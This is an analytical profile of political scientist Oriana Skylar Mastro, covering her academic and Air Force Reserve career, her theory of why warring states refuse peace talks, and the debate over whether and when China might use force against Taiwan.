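# Oriana Skylar Mastro: career, writings on China's military, and the wargame study of language models

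## Education, academic posts and Air Force Reserve service

Oriana Skylar Mastro is an American political scientist at Stanford University and a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force Reserve. She studies the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which the Communist Party commands. Much of her work concerns deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that the consequences of acting would be too severe, and war termination, which covers how and when wars end, including when enemies agree to talk. She has written two books, *The Costs of Conversation* (2019) and *Upstart* (2024). In 2024 she and five colleagues published a study comparing human experts with language models (AI systems trained on text) in a wargame. In a wargame, players act as decision-makers in a scripted crisis or war and choose what to do.

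Mastro's main post in late 2026 is center fellow at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), which houses several research centers on foreign policy and security. She directs the Indo-Pacific Policy Lab there and has a courtesy, or secondary, appointment as assistant professor of political science. As an Air Force reservist, she is the Pentagon's deputy chief of reserve China global strategy. The notes to a November 2026 episode of FSI's *World Class* podcast list all four posts, as do the CVs she issued earlier in the year. Her academic CV also lists a nonresident post at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and a Policy Leader Fellowship at the European University Institute. She dates the fellowship 2025-26, so it has probably ended.

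### Stanford, Carnegie and Princeton

Mastro came to Stanford mainly for drama and music, according to *AF Reservist is leading scholar on Chinese military*, a profile by Huffman that the Air Force published in 2017. She took up Mandarin because she liked languages and wanted a hard one, then took a year off from her degree for an immersion program in Beijing, where she studied for up to six hours a day. In her senior year she entered the honors program of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which is part of FSI, and found that she enjoyed studying the Chinese military. She graduated in 2006 with a BA in East Asian studies.

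She was a junior fellow at Carnegie from August 2006 to August 2007 under Michael Swaine, a specialist on the PLA. She, Swaine and two others edited *Assessing the Threat* (2007), a volume on the Chinese military and Taiwan's security published a year after she finished college.

She then studied politics at Princeton, earning an MA in 2009 and a PhD in 2013. She spent three summers doing defense research, at the RAND Corporation in 2008, at US Pacific Command in 2009, and in 2010 at the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank on Asian security. A Bradley fellowship paid for research in Beijing and Seoul. By the end of her doctorate she was working largely in Washington, as a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, from March 2012 to May 2013.

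### Joining the Air Force Reserve

Mastro's Carnegie research led to the suggestion that she join the military. In 2008 she gave a talk at a Naval War College conference on the military balance across the Taiwan Strait. She met Lt. Gen. Dan Leaf there, then deputy commander of Pacific Command (now Indo-Pacific Command), which oversees US operations in the region from Hawaii. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar combines military service and academic research*, she told Leaf that she wanted a summer internship at the command, and he proposed that she enlist. She replied that she was not very tough and had never fired a gun. She did the internship from June to September 2009 but soon came to agree with Leaf, because the Air Force could use someone with professional Mandarin and a knowledge of Chinese strategic thinking. She signed up that fall.

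Sources differ on when Mastro joined the Air Force. Huffman gives 2009, while the U.S. Air Force's *Major Oriana S. Mastro*, an official biography from December 2021, dates her commission as a second lieutenant to May 28, 2010. The dates can mostly be reconciled because Officer Training School came between them. Mastro took leave from Princeton to attend it at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama and finished as a distinguished graduate, although she needed remedial weightlifting to increase her push-up count. She told Stanford News that a commander wanted to discuss her academic performance. When she asked what there was to discuss, since she had perfect scores on every exam, he replied that nobody else in her unit did and asked why she was not helping them.

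Her professors supported the decision personally but told her that her academic career was effectively over. Mastro recalled thinking that she would not become a professor, but she enlisted anyway. This is her own account, given to a university news office and an Air Force news office. Georgetown University nevertheless hired her in 2013, the year she completed her doctorate.

### Work as a reservist

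Mastro serves as an individual mobilization augmentee (IMA). Unlike traditional reservists, who serve mostly on weekends, an IMA joins the staff of an active-duty organization or a government agency, usually for one or two longer blocks a year, and is ready to fill in there in wartime. The host organization gets extra staff cheaply, sometimes with civilian expertise it could not otherwise get. Huffman described Mastro's year in 2017 as 46 weeks at Georgetown and six weeks in the Air Force, although later in the same profile he put the military commitment at about two months.

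The table gives her assignments, with dates from Mastro's 2026 military CV. The ranks come from that CV and from the 2021 biography.

| Dates | Assignment | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sept. 2010 – Apr. 2013 | China strategist, Strategic Studies Group, Pentagon | Second lieutenant; first lieutenant from May 2012 |
| Apr. 2013 – Dec. 2014 | Asia-Pacific strategist, Asia-Pacific Cell, Pentagon | First lieutenant; captain from May 2014 |
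| Dec. 2014 – Feb. 2016 | Reserve air attaché for the Asia-Pacific, Bolling Air Force Base, Washington | Captain |
| Feb. 2016 – July 2018 | Political-military affairs strategist, Pacific Air Forces, Hawaii | Captain |
| July 2018 – July 2020 | Senior China analyst, Air Force headquarters, Pentagon | Captain; major from May 2019 |
| July 2020 – Apr. 2024 | Plans, then policy and posture, Indo-Pacific Command, Hawaii | Major |
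| Apr. 2024 – present | Deputy chief, Reserve China Global Strategy, Pentagon | Major; lieutenant colonel from Dec. 2024 |

In the first two jobs she worked for the chief of staff of the Air Force, the service's most senior officer. She wrote dozens of memos, briefed the chief in person, and helped the chief prepare for a trip to China in October 2013. She also did an annual tour at a US garrison in Seoul. As an attaché she provided regional expertise and translation.

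Mastro moved to Pacific Air Forces in 2016 partly because she had been working full days in uniform at the Pentagon and then hurrying across town to teach. She also wanted to see the operational side of the Air Force. Officers in Hawaii asked her what China was doing, why, and how it might respond to a given US policy, and her answers informed strategy and plans. She ran a training program on China for more than 120 staff officers and worked on the plan for where forces across the command would be based. In her current job, she supports senior Air Force leaders on competition with other great powers.

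Outsiders cannot easily judge how much any of this changed US strategy, because the memos and briefings are internal. The closest public evidence is her awards, which come from the military itself. The Air Force named her Individual Reservist of the Year in 2016, in the company grade category (lieutenants and captains), and again in 2022, in the field grade category (majors to colonels). Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center (APARC) reported the second award in *Center Fellow Oriana Skylar Mastro Named 2022 Air Force Individual Reservist*, which quotes the awarding Air Force office's reasons. Much of what the office counted was civilian work: six peer-reviewed articles and book chapters, 14 commentaries, and nearly 40 speaking engagements. The office also credited her with changes to operations and to national policy on the region, but did not name any.

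Her decorations include Meritorious Service Medals in 2018 and 2020 and a Defense Meritorious Service Medal in 2024. In 2025 she won an annual award from the headquarters of Air Force Reserve Command, again in the field grade category.

### Georgetown and the Washington think tanks

Mastro was an assistant professor of security studies at Georgetown from 2013 to 2020, teaching courses on security policy, research methods, the Chinese military and Chinese foreign policy. The job was on the tenure track, where a professor normally has six years to produce research. The university then sends the work to outside experts and decides whether to offer the professor a job for life or let them go. Georgetown gave Mastro a seventh year to make up for her time on duty. By Huffman's figures, she owed the Air Force between six weeks and two months a year, or about eight months to a year over six years,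 so the extra year covered that time but added little beyond it.

She spent the 2016-17 academic year away from teaching, as a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. She studied what China could and would do about North Korea's nuclear weapons in a crisis on the Korean peninsula, and published an article on this in *International Security* in 2018. In September 2017 she became a visiting scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank in Washington, and she was a nonresident senior fellow there from 2019 until December 2023. Her prizes from these years include the 2017 Ellis Joffe Prize for PLA Studies and a 2020 American Political Science Association award for *The Costs of Conversation*, as the best book in international security by an untenured faculty member.

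Mastro told Huffman that each career helped the other. Officers' questions suggested research topics, and she could introduce academics and people in the Pentagon to each other. She also said that military service gave her credibility with policymakers in a male-dominated field, where she often had to counter the assumption that women were less qualified. The best-documented example of one career helping the other is her first book, which began with a military wargame in which her team could not agree on how to bring the enemy to negotiations. She found that political scientists had little evidence on the question. In 2017 she was traveling to China several times a year to do research and meet leaders, and she often received invitations to conferences sponsored by the Chinese government.

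### Return to Stanford

Mastro says she became a center fellow at FSI in August 2020. Stanford News gives 2019, but her date fits better with her Georgetown job, which she says ended in summer 2020. Her 2021 Air Force biography describes the fellowship as a tenure-track position. Her courtesy appointment in political science began in January 2023. In May 2024 she rejoined the Carnegie Endowment as a nonresident scholar, nearly 17 years after leaving it as a junior fellow. According to her profile page there, she is writing a book on the military relationship between China and Russia.

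The biography on Stanford University's *Oriana Mastro* page still lists her at AEI and Indo-Pacific Command, which she left in December 2023 and April 2024, respectively. According to the same page, she taught a course on China and its military in 2023-24 and 2024-25, and one on Italy, China and the global order through Stanford's Florence program in the winter of 2025-26. She is due to teach International Security in a Changing World in the winter of 2026-27.

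She has directed the Indo-Pacific Policy Lab since July 2025, but it did not launch publicly until May 14 and 15, 2026. The lab is part of CISAC, where she did her undergraduate honors work. CISAC's announcement, *The Indo-Pacific Policy Lab Launch* (2026), lists three goals for the lab: producing academic research that policymakers can use on Indo-Pacific security, training younger specialists, and helping to mobilize American industry and civil society for a long competition. Many of the scheduled speakers had held office. Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, was to give the opening keynote, and Gen. CQ Brown, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was to give another. Mastro was scheduled to interview Adm. Samuel Paparo, head of the command where she had served as a reservist until two years earlier.

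In October 2026, Mastro spoke on an FSI panel at Stanford's reunion weekend about common misunderstandings of US competition with China (Morgan, 2026, *A Guide to Solving Global Challenges with Stanford Scholars*).

### Testimony to Congress

Alongside these jobs, Mastro has testified regularly in Washington. Her military CV lists ten testimonies between January 2011 and March 2025. She gave three to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or its subcommittees, two to House committees or subcommittees, and five to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress set up to report on the security side of trade with China. She prepared the first of them as a second lieutenant, two years before she received her doctorate.

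Carnegie counts nine testimonies, and Mastro gives six in the summary at the top of the same military CV. Both figures appear to be out of date. By the dates in her list, her total stood at six from September 2019 to June 2020 and at nine from April 2023 to March 2025, when she prepared the tenth testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

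## Her theories of wartime peace talks and of China's rise

Mastro's first book, *The Costs of Conversation* (2019), is about why countries at war often refuse to talk to each other and what leads them to start talking. Her second, *Upstart* (2024), is about how China became a great power in a world that the United States dominated.

### From a wargame to a dissertation

In the wargame that prompted her first book, Mastro and her teammates debated whether to escalate until the enemy gave in or to ease off. She told Stanford News that the scholars she then turned to mostly assumed that enemies talk throughout a war, which did not match what she knew from the military.

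In her contribution to Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-6* (2021), a set of reviews of the book on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, Mastro recalled that the question first came up while she was a China strategist at the Pentagon. She was still working on her doctorate at the time. Her dissertation project, *Settling the Score*, was about how fighting and bargaining together affect how long wars last and how they end. *The Great Divide* (Mastro, 2012), an article drawn from the project, dealt with the 1962 border war between China and India, in which the two sides held no talks.

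Mastro started from the idea that leaders fear looking weak. An enemy may take a government's willingness to talk as a sign that it cannot endure much more, and respond by escalating the war. The danger depends on what she called the cost differential, the gap between the war's current costs and the costs that a country could inflict and absorb in a total war. A country with a large gap has plenty of room to escalate, so its leaders can offer talks without much worry. Leaders with less room than their enemy will tend to refuse talks or set strict conditions.

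By the summer of 1962, India's posts in the western sector of the border faced a Chinese force five times as large. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had agreed to a summit in 1960 and had called refusing to talk childish, but his position hardened after China attacked on October 20. Four days later, Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai proposed that forces withdraw 20 kilometers from the line between the territory each side held, and that the two prime ministers meet. India immediately rejected the proposal. Chinese leaders had expected force to make India negotiate, but it made India less willing to do so.

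The book seems to develop the dissertation, since it covers the same war and builds on the same fear. It differs mainly in giving more weight to what a country can prove by fighting, which helps Mastro explain why a government changes its position partway through a war.

### Why leaders refuse to talk

In slides for a September 2019 talk, *Talking to the Enemy*, Mastro seeks to explain what she calls diplomatic posture. A government's posture is open if it is willing to talk to the enemy directly and without conditions, and closed if it refuses or insists on preconditions. According to a summary of the talk, NSI's *Talking to the Enemy* (2019), Mastro examined every war since World War II and found that nearly all began with a period of fighting without talks. By her count, at least one side refused to talk throughout the war in more than half of these cases.

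Mastro argues that leaders weigh two risks before they offer or accept talks. The first is that the enemy may see weakness and conclude that the other side has lowered its war aims, lost military strength or lost the will to fight. The second is that the enemy could respond by widening the war, fighting harder or holding out longer. Mastro calls the enemy's ability to do these things its strategic capacity, and looking weak carries little danger when that capacity is low.

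A government can reduce the first risk by showing that it is resilient. Mastro distinguishes resilience from resolve, the more familiar idea in research on bargaining. Resolve is willingness to bear the costs of war, whereas a resilient country, even one that is not winning, can absorb and deflect those costs, so putting more pressure on it would not be worthwhile. To show resilience, leaders may step up the fighting just before they talk, turn down offers, or set preconditions they know the enemy will not meet. Mastro considers such preconditions a stopgap that governments drop once talking becomes less risky.

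The second risk falls when the enemy runs out of good ways to escalate. Its army may already be fighting at full strength, its allies may refuse to support a larger war, or its leaders may conclude that more force would achieve little.

Accounts of the theory differ on whether both conditions are necessary. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI Center Fellow Wins Best Book in Security Studies Award*, which announced the book's 2020 prize, a government must both have shown enough strength and believe that the enemy has little capacity to escalate. In the roundtable, Mastro wrote that either condition would be enough. The difference matters for testing the theory, because the looser version allows for talks with an enemy that could still do a lot of damage.

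### China in the Korean War

China entered the Korean War in October 1950 and refused unconditional talks until July 1951. Officially, it insisted that any negotiations also cover Taiwan and China's representation at the United Nations. Mastro gives one explanation for the earlier part of this refusal and another for the later part, because China's aims changed.

Until February 1951, Mao Zedong wanted to drive the US-led UN forces off the peninsula and unify Korea under the North. An offer to talk might have suggested that he would settle for less, which would have encouraged the Americans to hold on. Zhou advised his colleagues to act as though the enemy was in a hurry and China was not. Mao pushed for a third offensive, which began on December 31, partly because he thought a pause would make the capitalist countries speculate about China's intentions.

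Mao then scaled back his aims, but China kept refusing talks for about four more months. UN forces had won several engagements, and American leaders still believed that their superior technology would prevail. Mastro argues that an offer to talk then would have looked like a result of China's defeats. The United States might have responded by escalating, which would have made a Chinese victory less likely and could have done more damage to China.

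By the summer, both risks had fallen. President Truman had dismissed Gen. Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to escalate, and prominent Americans publicly doubted that escalation would settle anything. American support for the war was declining. China had also launched a fifth offensive, partly to show that its setbacks early in the year had not crippled it. The Soviet Union suggested peace talks, and China responded favorably on July 2. The talks began on July 10, even though China's preconditions had not been met.

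Chinese leaders were still careful about how agreeing to talks would look. They used the Soviets to sound out the American position and accepted only after the United States had. The location, Kaesong, helped China present itself as the winner. Mao also told his commanders to prepare for a large attack and heavy bombing before or during the negotiations. This is some of the best evidence for Mastro's theory, because it shows that when Mao agreed to talk, he was planning for the danger she describes.

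Mastro argues against the obvious alternative explanation, that China talked because it was losing. She says that Mao was optimistic and that Chinese troop numbers tripled between July 1951 and 1953. The troop numbers are weak evidence, since a government might also send reinforcements because it feared defeat. Her better argument is that the two sides negotiated for two years with almost no movement, so they had clearly not agreed on the likely outcome when talks began. She also considers Mao's faith in military force and Soviet pressure as explanations. But Mao was open to talks with India in 1962, and China was getting less help from Moscow than it had expected and did not depend heavily on it. A harder problem for her theory is that American enthusiasm for escalation faded in the same few months in which China was proving its staying power. The Korean case therefore cannot show which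 of the two mattered more, or whether one would have been enough.

The book's three other cases are China in its 1962 war with India, India in the same war, and North Vietnam. Hanoi's leaders worried that if they agreed to talk, the United States would conclude that its bombing was working and put more into the war. They opened direct talks only after the Tet Offensive of 1968.

In slides from 2019, Mastro says that escalation does not bring an enemy to peace talks unless it destroys the enemy's capacity to fight, and that concessions or a credible promise not to escalate work better. Mediators can help by guaranteeing that promise, or by offering rewards for talking so that agreeing to talk looks less like weakness. In a conflict with China, she would appeal to countries friendly with Beijing, such as Pakistan, Russia and Cambodia.

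She also wants the United States to announce in peacetime that it will always talk to any enemy from the first day of a war, so that nobody could take an offer to talk as a signal. She admits that China might see the policy as a sign that Washington would not accept the burden of defending its allies, which would weaken deterrence.

### The 2021 roundtable

All five reviewers admired the book but questioned how much its theory explains. Kristopher Ramsay, a political scientist at Princeton, asked why any government refuses talks. An offer looks weak only if people already expect weak countries to make offers. If every government were always open to talks, an offer would not signal weakness. Xiaoyu Pu of the University of Nevada, Reno, wondered whether talking signals weakness in general or only in the cases Mastro chose, and suggested experiments to find out.

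Mastro conceded that the book does not fully explain where the fear comes from. People may naturally treat communication as a reward, which would explain why they give each other the silent treatment. She thinks it more likely that the link between talking and weakness is a convention, possibly left over from the long period when wars ended in surrender and talking meant arranging its details. Her proposal for a standing American offer depends on this second explanation, because governments can change a convention by behaving differently but would find human nature much harder to change.

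James Fearon of Stanford found the theory plausible partly because he had proposed something similar. His paper *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007) models a government negotiating with rebels. By accepting an offer, the rebels reveal that they are weak, and the government can then offer them less. He called this the ratchet effect. In Mastro's version, the enemy responds with more force instead of worse terms, though Fearon thought the two usually go together, since a side that expects to win will also demand more.

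Fearon's main objection concerned war aims, and Ramsay and Robert Trager of UCLA raised it too. Mastro designed the theory mainly for wars with limited aims, reasoning that a government seeking total victory may see no point in talking. Fearon replied that this is a rival explanation for refusing to talk, and that she should have tested it. He added that some governments want to remove the enemy's leaders because they would not trust them to keep any agreement, as the Bush administration did with Saddam Hussein. None of Mastro's four cases is of this kind.

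Mastro answered that the pointlessness of talks cannot fully explain why governments refuse them. Fighting is so damaging that if talking had no drawbacks, some governments would try it even with little hope of success. She also thinks that most countries expect a negotiated end from early on, whatever they say in public. North Vietnam's internal documents support this for one of her cases. The Korean War tests the two explanations more cleanly than either side of the exchange showed. Total aims and fear of looking weak can both explain why China refused talks up to February 1951. Only the fear can explain why Mao still refused in the months after that, when he had already lowered his aims. This supports her theory, but only for about four months of one war.

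Trager pointed out that pressure sometimes works, as when British and French victories and Austrian threats forced Russia to negotiate an end to the Crimean War on terms it already planned to overturn. Mastro replied that this was a decision to settle, whereas her theory is about the decision to start talking. She suggested that escalation may make talks less likely to begin but more likely to succeed once begun. This distinction is reasonable, but it complicates her advice. A commander might need to ease off to start talks and then press harder to finish them, even though the enemy could anticipate the second step.

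Todd Hall of Oxford thought that Mastro had neglected the benefits of talking. For example, a country under attack might offer talks to look reasonable and attract outside help, even at the risk of looking weak. Mastro agreed in principle but said that she had found no case in which the expected terms of a settlement decided whether leaders talked. Her reply does not cover the military benefits. Ramsay noted that Hanoi hoped to use the opening of talks to regroup and to move more freely during a pause in the bombing, which seems to be a benefit that leaders took into account.

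Hall also asked why leaders who are so afraid of looking weak do not recognize the same fear in their enemies, a question Mastro left open. In 1962, Zhou's army had just invaded India, yet he could not understand India's refusal to talk and complained, "They wouldn't talk with us!"

### Evidence beyond the four cases

Mastro selected her four cases from 38 major interstate wars, limiting them to Asia and a 20-year period to make them comparable. Hall and Fearon both observed that four such cases cannot establish a general pattern. Broader data do support her starting point. Fearon cited work by Eric Min, a political scientist at UCLA, who studied 93 wars between 1816 and 2007 and found that negotiations took place on only 17% of the days of fighting.

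Min's data fit less well with the idea that talking is always costly. In his doctoral dissertation, *Negotiation in war*, he found that before 1945 talks were rare but tended to end wars quickly, because agreeing to them signaled weakness so strongly. Since 1945 talks have been much more common and less likely to lead to peace, and countries often use them to regroup. All of Mastro's cases come from this later period, when an offer should have been less damaging by Min's account. Min also gives outside pressure a larger role than Mastro does. In *Fighting to Talk*, he predicts when negotiations will occur from the pressure third parties can apply and from what each side has learned on the battlefield. Mastro expected third parties to matter mainly when they were powerful patrons of one side, and she acknowledged in the roundtable that the role of equal allies needed more work.

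Mastro and Siegel (2023) followed up with a mathematical model in which countries differ in how great a burden they find war and in how resilient they are, and can signal their resilience separately from their decision to talk. In the model, a country becomes open to talks only after it has shown enough resilience to reduce the risk of escalation. This confirms that the argument is logically consistent. But according to APARC's *Decoding Diplomacy*, the main case study is again North Vietnam, so the paper adds less evidence that the pattern is general.

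Mastro has also used her research to predict how China would behave in a future war. In a summary of this work, she argues that as China grows more powerful, it will be more inclined to talk only to weaker opponents and to rely on escalation to bring about peace. If her book is right that escalation rarely gets an enemy to talk, a war fought this way could last a long time.

### *Upstart* and China's rise

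*Upstart* is about competition in peacetime. Mastro asks how China came to challenge the United States economically and militarily, which hardly anyone thought possible thirty years ago. She groups China's methods into three strategies: emulation, exploitation and entrepreneurship. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, she argues that China partly followed the American example but also took advantage of American vulnerabilities and used its own strengths. If she is right, anyone who measured China's progress by how closely it copied the United States would have underestimated it. She also advises the United States on how to keep its competitive edge.

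Mastro's earlier article "The Stealth Superpower", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, described how China uses ambiguity to gain influence around the world and what the United States could do in response. It won a prize for writing on American foreign policy and grand strategy. *Upstart* won a silver medal for books on international business and globalization in the 2026 Axiom Business Book Awards.

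## Whether China will use force over Taiwan, and how to deter it

Mastro's best-known policy argument is that China could soon go to war for Taiwan. The island has governed itself since 1949, when the losing side in the Chinese Civil War retreated there, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. In *The Taiwan Temptation*, published in the July/August 2021 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, she argued that Chinese leaders were seriously considering a war they had once regarded as a fantasy, though she did not call an invasion imminent.

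### The 2021 argument

Mastro drew some of her evidence from President Xi Jinping's speeches. In 2017 he made unification a requirement for "national rejuvenation", his main political program, and in 2019 he said the existing arrangement could not continue from generation to generation. Scholars and strategists in Beijing told her that Xi had no explicit timeline but wanted unification to be part of his legacy. Even people there who dismissed fears of an invasion acknowledged that Xi's military advisers were telling him China could now take Taiwan with acceptable consequences.

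Meanwhile, peaceful unification looked less and less likely. Fewer Taiwanese considered themselves Chinese, and in 2020 China cracked down on Hong Kong, whose "one country, two systems" arrangement was supposed to make unification attractive to Taiwan.

Mastro described four campaigns the PLA was preparing: missile and air strikes on Taiwan, a blockade, strikes on US forces nearby, and a landing. She thought few defense experts doubted that China could carry out the first three. A landing was far from certain to succeed, but the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation had recently run wargames in which the United States lost and China completed an invasion in days or weeks. Senior American officers disagreed about the danger. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2021), which hosted a debate between Mastro and Lyle Goldstein that July, Adm. Philip Davidson had told Congress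 that an attack could come within six years. Gen. Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that China had little intention of taking Taiwan by force and could not yet do it.

Mastro wrote that China could start slowly, which would leave the United States to fire the first shot between the two powers. But if Chinese leaders were sure the United States would intervene, they would have a reason to hit American bases first. A more credible American threat could therefore make an attack on US forces more likely once Beijing had decided on war.

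She did not think ending "strategic ambiguity", the American practice of not saying whether the United States would defend Taiwan, would help much, because Chinese leaders already assumed that it would. Deterring them depended on whether they expected to win anyway. She considered deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would physically fail. This would require antiship missiles and armed drones near Taiwan and much better surveillance. She thought the most effective deterrent would be a large coalition committed to punishing China economically, politically and militarily, but called that a remote possibility.

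### The case for a patient China

*Foreign Affairs* printed three replies in its next issue, along with Mastro's response, *Strait of Emergency?* The critics' best argument was that China did not need to take such a risk. Bonny Lin and David Sacks wrote that Chinese leaders expected Taiwan to conclude eventually that its prosperity depended on the mainland. Together, the mainland and Hong Kong bought 45% of Taiwan's exports in 2020. Kharis Templeman thought Taiwan's future depended on American willingness to defend it, and that Beijing had reason to think that willingness would weaken. He also warned that Mastro's argument could help people who wanted to abandon the island.

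Several China specialists took a similar view that July in ChinaFile's *Will Beijing Invade Taiwan?* (2021). Ryan Hass compared Chinese pressure to a dimmer rather than a switch, and worried that watching for an invasion fleet would distract people from the pressure Taiwan already faced. Bonnie Glaser argued that Beijing cared more about preventing Taiwan's independence than achieving unification, and that even a stalemate could threaten the Communist Party's legitimacy at home.

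Mastro replied that China had tried inducements and limited coercion for decades without getting any closer to unification. In a September 2020 poll, only 6% of Taiwanese wanted unification, either immediately or eventually. Her argument about Taiwanese opinion is stronger than her critics'. But their argument only requires Chinese leaders to believe that patience will work, whether or not it will.

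### Whether the PLA can take the island

In *Don't Fall for the Invasion Panic* (2021), Rachel Esplin Odell and Eric Heginbotham compared an invasion with the American capture of Okinawa in 1945. The United States used a fleet of 2.4 million tons, supported by 22 aircraft carriers, against a Japanese garrison about the size of Taiwan's active army. China's amphibious fleet totaled 0.4 million tons and would have to stay off Taiwan's coast for weeks, exposed to antiship missiles and American submarines. Civilian ships could carry more troops, but they unload slowly and would have to share a limited number of landing craft. Odell and Heginbotham rated China's chances as poor for at least the next decade. Lin and Sacks added that the Pentagon designs its wargames to strain American forces, so it assumes in them that the PLA has already mastered some of the hardest operations in war.

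Mastro answered that Japan had more than six million troops in 1945, while Taiwan had 88,000 and a poorly trained reserve. But the comparison she was answering was with the garrison on Okinawa, not the whole Japanese military. Her better point was that China could call on thousands of militia vessels, more than the United States had the munitions to sink, though she did not explain how those ships would unload.

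Exercises in which civilian ships land heavy equipment without a port would be good evidence on whether an invasion could succeed, as would figures for American stocks of antiship missiles. The evidence published since 2021 is mixed. In a wargame that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 24 times and published in 2023, the invasion failed in most runs, though the defenders took heavy losses. But Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* cites two admissions in the 2025 US National Security Strategy: American forces cannot maintain deterrence along the island chain nearest China without help from allies, and China could in some scenarios gain an advantage that makes Taiwan impossible to defend.

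In March 2025, Mastro told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the PLA was still working on command and logistics and would probably finish in three to four years. That would be in 2028 or 2029, a little later than Davidson's estimate and a few years earlier than Odell and Heginbotham's.

### What Chinese leaders believe

Mastro argued in 2021 that Chinese leaders' view of their chances of winning would matter more than their actual chances. Lin and Sacks suspected that China was exaggerating its confidence to demoralize Taiwan and the United States. Mastro replied that even the cockiest Chinese analysts did not say a war would be easy, and that American government and think tank reports supported her assessment of the PLA. But those reports assess the PLA's abilities rather than Xi's view of them. She relied heavily on private conversations in Beijing for evidence of what Xi believes,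 and readers cannot check those.

In a commentary republished by the Freeman Spogli Institute, Mastro argued that the US withdrawal from Afghanistan would probably make Chinese war planners more cautious.

Only a record of what commanders tell Xi would settle the matter, and outsiders are unlikely to see one. Mastro's own later statements suggest that Xi was less confident than she had implied. In *This Is What America Is Getting Wrong About China and Taiwan*, a 2023 essay in The New York Times, she wrote that doubts about the PLA and the prospect of retaliation were restraining him for the time being. In her 2025 testimony, she said the PLA was still several years from telling Xi it was ready, although in 2021 she had reported that his advisers were already saying something very close to that. The Hoover Institution's *Defending Taiwan* summarizes the more cautious view of the analyst Eyck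 Freymann, who thinks that Xi can probably be deterred but that nobody knows how much risk he would accept.

### How far economic costs restrain China

Nearly 60% of China's exports went to the United States and its allies in 2021, and Mastro acknowledged that losing this trade could threaten Xi's plans. But she expected a much milder response, because foreign governments had done little about the crackdowns in Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Hass thought the danger to China was greater, because it imports food and fuel and its navy could not protect the long supply lines.

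In her reply to the critics, Mastro wrote that economic costs were unlikely to decide whether China used force, since Xi put sovereignty first. Four years later she told the Senate committee that if the Chinese believed an attack would end trade with US allies and partners, "they would never do it", as reported in The Star's *Beijing would not attack Taiwan if it believed trade would suffer* (2025). This is compatible with her original essay, in which the threat of isolation would work if only Beijing believed it, but it is hard to reconcile with her reply. If Xi put sovereignty above the economy, even a believable threat to trade might not stop him.

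Mastro had predicted that China would face only symbolic measures. The closest thing to a test of that prediction is the sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which went well beyond the symbolic. In a commentary for *Foreign Policy*, Mastro called Russia's inability to escape economic punishment a disaster for President Vladimir Putin, but wrote that China had started working to reduce the same risks about ten years earlier. China is also a far more important trading partner than Russia, so its customers would have more to lose from sanctions. Public commitments by those customers to cut trade would be better evidence than the Russian case.

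### What Chinese statements prove

Both sides quoted the same Chinese officials. Mastro cited an April 2021 interview in which Le Yucheng, the vice foreign minister, said that China ruled out no option. Lin and Sacks pointed out that Le also called unification a "historical process" in that interview. Glaser noted that Xi reaffirmed peaceful reunification in his speech at the Communist Party's centenary that July, and Mastro quoted his warning in the speech that foreigners who tried to bully China would have their heads bashed bloody.

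Mastro had reason to take the threats seriously, since Xi had declared his intentions in the South China Sea and Hong Kong before acting on them. But she also wrote that Chinese leaders would pay lip service to peaceful unification until the day war broke out. If so, their peaceful statements are no evidence of their intentions, and it is not clear why their threats should be much stronger evidence, because a government that hoped to win without fighting would also make threats. Preparations that are hard to fake, such as calling up reserves or gathering transport ships, would be better evidence.

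China had not invaded Taiwan by early December 2026. This does not support either side's view, because in 2021 Mastro agreed with Templeman that an invasion was unlikely in the next four years.

### Whether Chinese power has peaked

Analysts also disagree about when the danger will be greatest. The political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley have argued that China is near the peak of its power and may attack before it declines. Scott Swift, a retired admiral, said in the ChinaFile discussion that Beijing would be more likely to look for a solution abroad, possibly in Taiwan, if economic growth faltered. Mastro and the economist Derek Scissors disagreed in an August 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, "China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power".

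That position fits her earlier one. In 2021 she thought China would hold off for a few years mainly because it could use the time to prepare. A peaking China would be most dangerous right away, but she thought the danger would grow as the PLA fixed its weaknesses. But a country gaining strength also has a reason to keep waiting. Mastro's answer was that American decline makes Chinese strategists feel more urgency, because they fear the United States would make a last, reckless attempt to stay on top.

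Brandon Yoder, who later wrote with Mastro about Taiwan, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The War in Iran and Cross-Strait Stability* (2026), Yoder argues that the Iran war reduced American power but did not make an attack on Taiwan more likely, because a weaker United States threatens China less and Beijing can expect to get Taiwan peacefully if it waits. Whether a stronger China attacks may therefore depend on whether its leaders still think waiting will work.

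### Adding assurance to deterrence

Assurance is a credible promise that an opponent will not suffer for holding back. Responsible Statecraft's *Warnings of an imminent Chinese invasion of Taiwan miss the mark* (2021) criticized Mastro's essay soon after it appeared and called for the United States to assure China that Washington would not push for Taiwan's independence. Odell and Heginbotham made a similar case. Mastro answered that she wanted to change where American forces were and what they could do, without changing US policy on Taiwan's status. She had argued elsewhere that the United States should not demand the island's independence even if it won a war over Taiwan.

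By 2023 her advice centered on reassuring China. In her *New York Times* essay, she wrote that officials and experts she had met in Beijing worried less about American forces than about political gestures, such as congressional visits to Taiwan and President Biden's promises to defend it. She argued that the United States might be able to deter a war that Xi merely wanted, but might never be strong enough to deter one he considered necessary to avoid losing Taiwan forever. She therefore wanted Biden to repeat that the United States neither supported independence nor opposed peaceful unification, to discourage congressional visits, and to threaten to veto provocative bills.

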